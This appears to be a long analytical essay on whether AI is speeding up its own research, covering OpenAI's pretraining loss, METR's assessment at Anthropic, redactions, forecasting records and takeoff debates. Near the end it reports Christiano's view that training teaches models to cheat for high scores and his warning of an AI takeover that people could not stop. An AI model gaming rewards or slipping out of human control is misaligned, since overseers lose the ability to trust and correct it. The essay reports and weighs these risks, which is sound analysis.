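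Epoch AI separately found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, perhaps because labs had not trained their models for such conditions. So a new training method can nearly double the pace without any feedback loop, and the gain may be largest on the kind of task the method rewards.

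### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. Pachocki calls the loss by its other name, log-perplexity. OpenAI calculated it on a fixed set of data kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability a model gave the actual next token, from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki associates these seemingly small gains with fluent conversation, productive step-by-step reasoning, and, below 0.8, major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which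 loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

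But the old line averages two very different periods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's in 2026. So OpenAI had already made part of the 2026 improvement a year earlier by using a bigger model.

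This fits an explanation that does not depend on AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model the company was preparing in March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could apply the ideas from those two years and use chips it had bought in the meantime. These unused ideas and chips would be an overhang, and the steep fall would end when OpenAI had used them up.

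OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says in a footnote to his post that the steep fall came mainly from long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly from automation. The company adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki's warning about AI-driven research is mostly about the future. He thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027.

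Ord suspects the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a model that predicts the text equally well gets a higher loss. That could hide progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look more abrupt. It could not produce the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed something else at that time.

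OpenAI also admits that the test data are few and come from one company's code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact. The later mathematical results suggest he is right about the direction, since OpenAI's models made a real leap in 2026. The factor of seven is much less certain, because it depends on a handful of recent models and on an old trend that was flat for most of its length.

A fall in loss also can't be converted directly into a gain in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their ECI scores were 127 and 149, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at the index's usual pace. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and the acceleration would not have shown up in measurements of loss.

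Even so, the rate matters if new abilities appear at particular levels of loss. Pachocki reports that earlier models had tried long-standing mathematical problems for over a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He expects further unfamiliar abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent pace, but would have taken almost three years at the old one.

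### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is causing an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how Anthropic develops its models. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, algorithms, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

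METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This removes the distortion from release dates that makes public records hard to interpret. However, METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models rather than testing them itself.

Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of them may be different stages of post-training on the same pretrained model, and an improvement of that kind completes only part of the loop. The short gaps between these models therefore do not mean that the generation time has fallen to a month or two.

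METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks progress on benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and how to convert test results into a single scale, and those choices affect the estimate a lot. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

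METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the first reason is right, part of the doubling is a return to the industry's normal pace after a slow start.

Part of the new pace could also be a one-time jump. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Claude Opus, so its arrival might have raised the scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support this explanation, but the newer internal models do not fit it. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

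dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, combines the two explanations. A jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches METR's data quite well. The difference matters for the next year. On the chart, Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the new slope lasts, the company gains another 29 points. With a slope 1.63 times the old one, it gains about 25, and if the whole change was a one-time step, it gains only 15.

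| Way of analysing the index | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 times after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where answers can be checked with a program or a marking scheme. It is also based partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

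If compute grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double for the overall pace of AI progress to double. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. Davidson and Houlden assumed that compute and software each used to supply half of AI progress. On that assumption, if compute still supplies half a year's worth of progress at the old pace each year, software must now supply one and a half years' worth, three times what it did before.

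### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2, so the pace without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same share would mean that AI added 0.24, and if it rose to 3, that AI added 1.6.

The 80% figure is METR's judgement rather than a measurement. METR reached it after ruling out faster growth in training compute and weighing what staff said about the other possible causes. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share grew later. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share, and one whom METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

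One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Most of the gain comes from this kind of help. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people, though staff saw early signs that this could change soon. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

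The most dramatic figures come from informal emoji polls of Anthropic staff on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. In October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that earlier polls gave a median multiplier of 2 for Opus 4.6 in February and a geometric mean of 4 for Mythos Preview. The reported multiplier therefore rose about sixfold in eight months, while the growth of AECI scores fitted a single line.

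METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a report on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) recalls that people in an earlier experiment overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could still mean only a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that limits progress but doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole process goes about twice as fast. That 45% would include training runs and decisions about what is worth trying.

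Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the number is still informative. If code is, line for line, as good and as concise as it was before 2025, then every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. The condition is hard to meet, since AI agents can produce long programs with little effort and people have less reason to keep them short. Doubling every researcher's output would also not double the pace of progress if compute for experiments is scarce.

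### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages, and the missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

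Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

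This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of a better training method, but a weaker one for withholding a growth rate. Publishing how fast algorithmic efficiency has risen would help outsiders estimate the returns parameter, and competitors would learn little about how to achieve the same rise. OpenAI published its record of loss despite a similar concern.

There are other reasons for caution. Any evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason not to offend it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capability research. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

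The evidence suggests that Anthropic's public statements somewhat understated how much AI was accelerating its research. In August, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

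### Why the two companies' accounts differ

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while OpenAI attributes most of its own to long-term research and compute. These explanations may differ partly because the companies did speed up for different reasons. OpenAI apparently had a backlog in pretraining that it could clear in a few months, and a company without one would need to speed up in some other way.

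Another difference is that OpenAI's loss record covers only pretraining, while Anthropic's index covers finished models, including all the gains from reinforcement learning. AI agents may help more with post-training than with pretraining, because in post-training they can build tasks, run short experiments and check the results quickly, while pretraining runs take months. Anthropic has since published some data on its own pretraining loss, which should make comparisons easier, but losses from different companies are comparable only if the tokenizers and test data are the same.

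The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's index may have risen unusually slowly before late 2025, and OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. Either slow period would make a return to normal progress look like an acceleration, and the size of this effect could differ between the two companies. METR's calculation for all developers, 1.4 times the old rate, is less affected by one company's slow years. It is probably the better guide to the industry, though it includes companies that use AI for research much less.

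Finally, people can attribute the same gain to different causes. Suppose a researcher had an idea for a better training method in 2024, nobody had time to implement it, and a team of AI agents did so in a week in 2026. OpenAI could attribute the gain to long-term research, while METR, which asked how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, could attribute it to AI. Both would be right, but only METR's question is relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development.

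### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons and forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favour well-defined problems. In real work, the goal may be vague, the relevant information may not be written down, and success may be a matter of opinion.

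Naam bases this on data released by OpenAI and Google about how AI performs on work inside the companies. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He also says the gap between forecasts and performance on real work is widening.

METR's Anthropic study does not refute this, because it also measured progress on well-specified tasks. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. A model could improve twice as fast at benchmark problems but hardly any faster at deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time, and the work that is hard to check would then slow the rest.

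Naam's evidence also has limits. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend. Staff probably give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would lower the success rate even if the models were improving quickly. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company had not released anything as detailed as OpenAI's. METR, which did have access to internal information at Anthropic, mentions evidence that the index has sometimes underestimated the growth of AI's real-world effect.

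OpenAI's pretraining loss is also relevant because it measures a result of research rather than performance on a test of short tasks. If messy work were severely holding research back, the results should have slowed down too, but they arrived faster. Given the backlog in OpenAI's pretraining, this doesn't prove that AI was responsible, but it is evidence against the idea that problems with real tasks have kept research as a whole at its old speed.

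Naam is therefore probably right that time horizons are a poor guide to how long an AI can work unattended, and that extrapolating them to tasks of a year or more is unsafe. This weakens forecasts of full automation more than it weakens METR's estimate of the present pace. AI can double the speed of research by helping people with many short tasks, even if it can't do a long one unattended.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

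A company that moves at twice its old speed is not necessarily in an intelligence explosion. If the pace stays at 2, three calendar years bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it is 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, they bring 14:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays at twice the old rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

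The first year is the same in both cases, and it is the only year METR has measured. Its main analysis also fits just one slope before October 2025 and another after it, which can show that the pace has changed but not whether it is still increasing. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the details.

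The growth equation gives a rough idea of how strong the loop must be to continue without more people and chips. Suppose software efficiency triples with each old year of progress and β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.4. Research then becomes about a third less productive with each old year, so AI would have to speed it up by a factor of 1.55 over the same period to keep the pace steady.

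METR's central estimates imply less than that. The pace is 2 with AI's extra help and about 1.2 without it, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. That speedup built up over roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace, or a factor of about 1.3 for each of those years. On these numbers the loop is running but is too weak to sustain itself, and progress would slow if Anthropic stopped growing. But if β is 0.2, the required factor falls to about 1.25, and the loop is just strong enough. Nobody knows β well enough to choose between these values, and AI's contribution could grow abruptly if models start to do whole projects without help.

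In practice Anthropic and OpenAI are still adding people and chips, so the pace could keep rising even if the loop could not sustain itself. Another year of data would help, but perhaps less than hoped. A steady pace of 3, which METR would not find surprising, produces six years of progress at the old rate in two calendar years, and so does a pace of 2 in the first year and 4 in the second. The totals differ clearly only after the third year, when the steady pace has produced 9 and the other, if it doubles again to 8, has produced 14. Before then, the best evidence would be the pace of improvement from one internal model to the next, which outsiders can see only when a company allows it.

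## What forecasters and insiders expected and what happened

People outside the labs can't see the internal models, so they have to rely partly on the judgement of forecasters and insiders. Both groups have made predictions that anyone can now check. Many expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and some expected it to improve much faster.

A forecast can be wrong about when AI will reach a milestone or about whether progress will be steady or sudden. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to gain 5 points a year on a test, starting from zero, but it gains 15 a year. After four years it scores 60 instead of 20, reaching 60 eight years early through steady progress. If it had gained 5 points in each of the first three years and 45 in the fourth, it would have reached the same score through a discontinuity. Someone who had forecast only the final score would be equally surprised in both cases.

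### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, started a forecasting contest. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
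|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predicted a score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic. That month, Wei announced that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the IMO. He recalled his forecast in the announcement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reprints.

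The contest's average prize was only about $20 per question, and its website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast of MATH scores without those limits, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would pass 50% by 2026.

MATH is the best candidate here for a forecasting error about the shape of progress. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% in one step, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But few groups had seriously tried the benchmark, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend.

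Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several forecasts for June 2023, including his own. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above it. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had also predicted most of the sources of the gains on MATH, but forgot that later models would train on more data. After one surprise, he and Metaculus predicted the next year quite well by assuming faster progress.

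The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about AI and other dangers. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting all kinds of events. In the first round, the typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, because most had not taken Minerva into account. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities for what actually happened:

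| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models led to all four results, so the four mistakes are not independent. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong every time.

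The experts did better on AI, but over the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. People with more accurate short-term forecasts did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little help in deciding whom to believe about takeoff.

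AI researchers' expectations have also changed quickly. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2022, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, 13 years earlier. The researchers need not have come to expect a jump. Steady progress about one and a half times as fast as they had assumed would be enough to explain the change, because the remaining progress would then take 25 years from 2022 instead of 38.

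### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted a bet that would test their views of takeoff, but the clearest disagreement they could find was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that this would happen from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

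In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI both solved five of the six problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered officially, graded its own model's answers. Christiano confirmed the outcome on a prediction market that tracked the bet.

Yudkowsky won, but the two forecasts had been fairly close. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, since he gave an AI winning gold twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 52% to 48%. Christiano thought even this calculation might overstate the evidence, because neither had studied the question carefully.

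He had also said in advance that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people put into a problem than on the slow, smooth growth of models. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. The bet could not test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on AI that proves theorems.

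The gold medal did not show a jump in capability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 for the five solved problems, on a scale used by the coach of the US team. An earlier version of Google's model had solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Neither gold-winning model solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. The contest usually has two hard problems, but that year it had only one, and five full solutions were just enough for gold.

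The models mainly improved in reliability. With one attempt at each problem, both produced five proofs without a logical gap, although no program could check proofs written in ordinary language. So people who had given the event a 2% or 8% chance were badly wrong about the date, but the improvement looked modest to anyone who had followed the models through the spring.

### Forecasts that were too fast

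Predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion have a worse record. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. Two years later, AI could do a lot of programming, but people still directed the research at every leading lab.

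These predictions got the dates wrong, which shows that people can find the case for rapid self-improvement convincing for decades without being able to tell when it will start. The wrong dates don't rule out that AI could improve itself rapidly once it can do research. Good and Yudkowsky also had no measurements of AI research to work from, while recent forecasters have many.

Ordinary AI forecasts may sometimes have been too fast as well. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. The same forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament also overestimated clean energy. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01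 million. So their underestimates of AI were not simply due to distrust of all new technology.

People who already expect powerful AI soon might be especially likely to predict too much. A survey about 2025, which 421 people answered around the start of that year, is a good test of this, because half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

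| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
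| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group overestimated progress on one benchmark, underestimated it on two and was almost exactly right about the other two. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The forecasts were much more accurate than in 2022, which suggests that benchmark progress in 2025 was fast but fairly regular.

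The forecasts were furthest off on how much customers would spend on AI. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was partly out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only about $19 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world soon did not expect customers to spend so much so quickly.

### What insiders expect from automated research

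*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two thought this automation could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

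The researchers agreed about what could happen but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab staff. Lab staff can see unreleased models and how colleagues use them, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs gain if investors share that expectation. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research to themselves, which would make it harder for anyone else to judge who is right.

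In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

Clark based this mostly on public test results. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research papers. In September 2024 the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest part, and 15 months later another scored 95.5%. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

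AI did less well at improving other models through post-training. In March and April 2026, the best systems scored 25 to 28% on a test of this, while the versions made by human researchers scored 51%.

The weak point in Clark's argument is the step from engineering to research. He accepted that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but argued that the field mostly advances through patient work, such as making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, AI could keep improving itself without much originality, though more slowly. He counted the lack of great creative results in the ten years since AlphaGo as weak evidence against his forecast. AI's mathematical discoveries later in 2026 weakened that evidence, but mathematics has quick and certain checks that much AI research lacks.

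On 28 September 2026 Clark joined a much larger group in a public warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, their central claim was that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They cited Anthropic's figures for its own research and development, in which the share done by AI with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

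Figures like these imply different dates depending on the assumed growth curve. The share would reach 90% in September 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, or around January 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate or contribute most to progress.

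The warning was more cautious than many of the headlines about it. As Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, it calls an explosion far from certain and lists things that could prevent one, including limited compute, diminishing returns and slow training runs. The same uncertainties appear in the growth models. Two of the people behind those models, Davidson and Eth, also signed the warning, so it is not independent support for their work. The warning's case for preparing does not depend on an explosion being likely. It argues that governments need to prepare beforehand, with independent evaluators, mandatory incident reporting and ways to pause some of the work, because there may be too little time once an explosion begins.

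### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, has changed its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 described an intelligence explosion in 2027. By the beginning of 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly and wrote that better methods had made them somewhat more confident.

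Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

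The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. From METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

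| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automated tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full model, but keep only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

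The dates are close together partly because the methods share evidence, much of it from one company over about a year. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. Based on METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace, it could be from about 1.2 to 2.1, and 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the model.

When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens, the model itself may be wrong. The last method, which keeps only the few simulations that match the new figure, doesn't correct this because those simulations still share the model's other assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their calculations might contain mistakes.

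Their first method gives 2027 even if progress gets no faster than it is now. A superhuman researcher could therefore arrive that year through steady progress, and a forecaster who had expected it in 2035 would be very surprised even though there had been no jump. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns parameter and the generation time, and we couldn't infer either from a correct forecast of the arrival date.

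The same month, Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he sees some risk even within six to 12 months. He also says no quantitative model supports any particular number, so these are personal judgements.

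Christiano has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of how AI capabilities will grow. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, judging by progress since 2018, he thinks the world could have billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything within four years. He also raised the possibility that progress could accelerate. He said that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, though he called machine learning messier and more dependent on compute. His forecast of a takeover also depends on what AI systems try to do, because he thinks current training teaches them to pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating.

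Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes expecting an AI takeover within months as an outlier view even among people who fear one, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away. It also points out how small this community is. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has said that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters in the survey about 2025, which is a good reason to take her seriously on next year's benchmarks. But several alarmed forecasts from the same circle, mostly in response to the same METR report, should count for much less than several independent ones.

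## Why a jump feels close to those watching

Many people who use or build AI feel that it is about to leap ahead. An actual acceleration could cause that feeling, but so could several other things. A useful test for each cause is whether it would produce the same feeling if AI were improving steadily.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said they had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

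ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which programmers had been able to use since March 2022. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's judgements of which answers were better. According to Manke's interview with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, this method came from a paper whose first author was Paul Christiano. That paper reported tests on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used the method to teach language models to summarise text. The main change in November was that anyone could talk to the model for free on a website.

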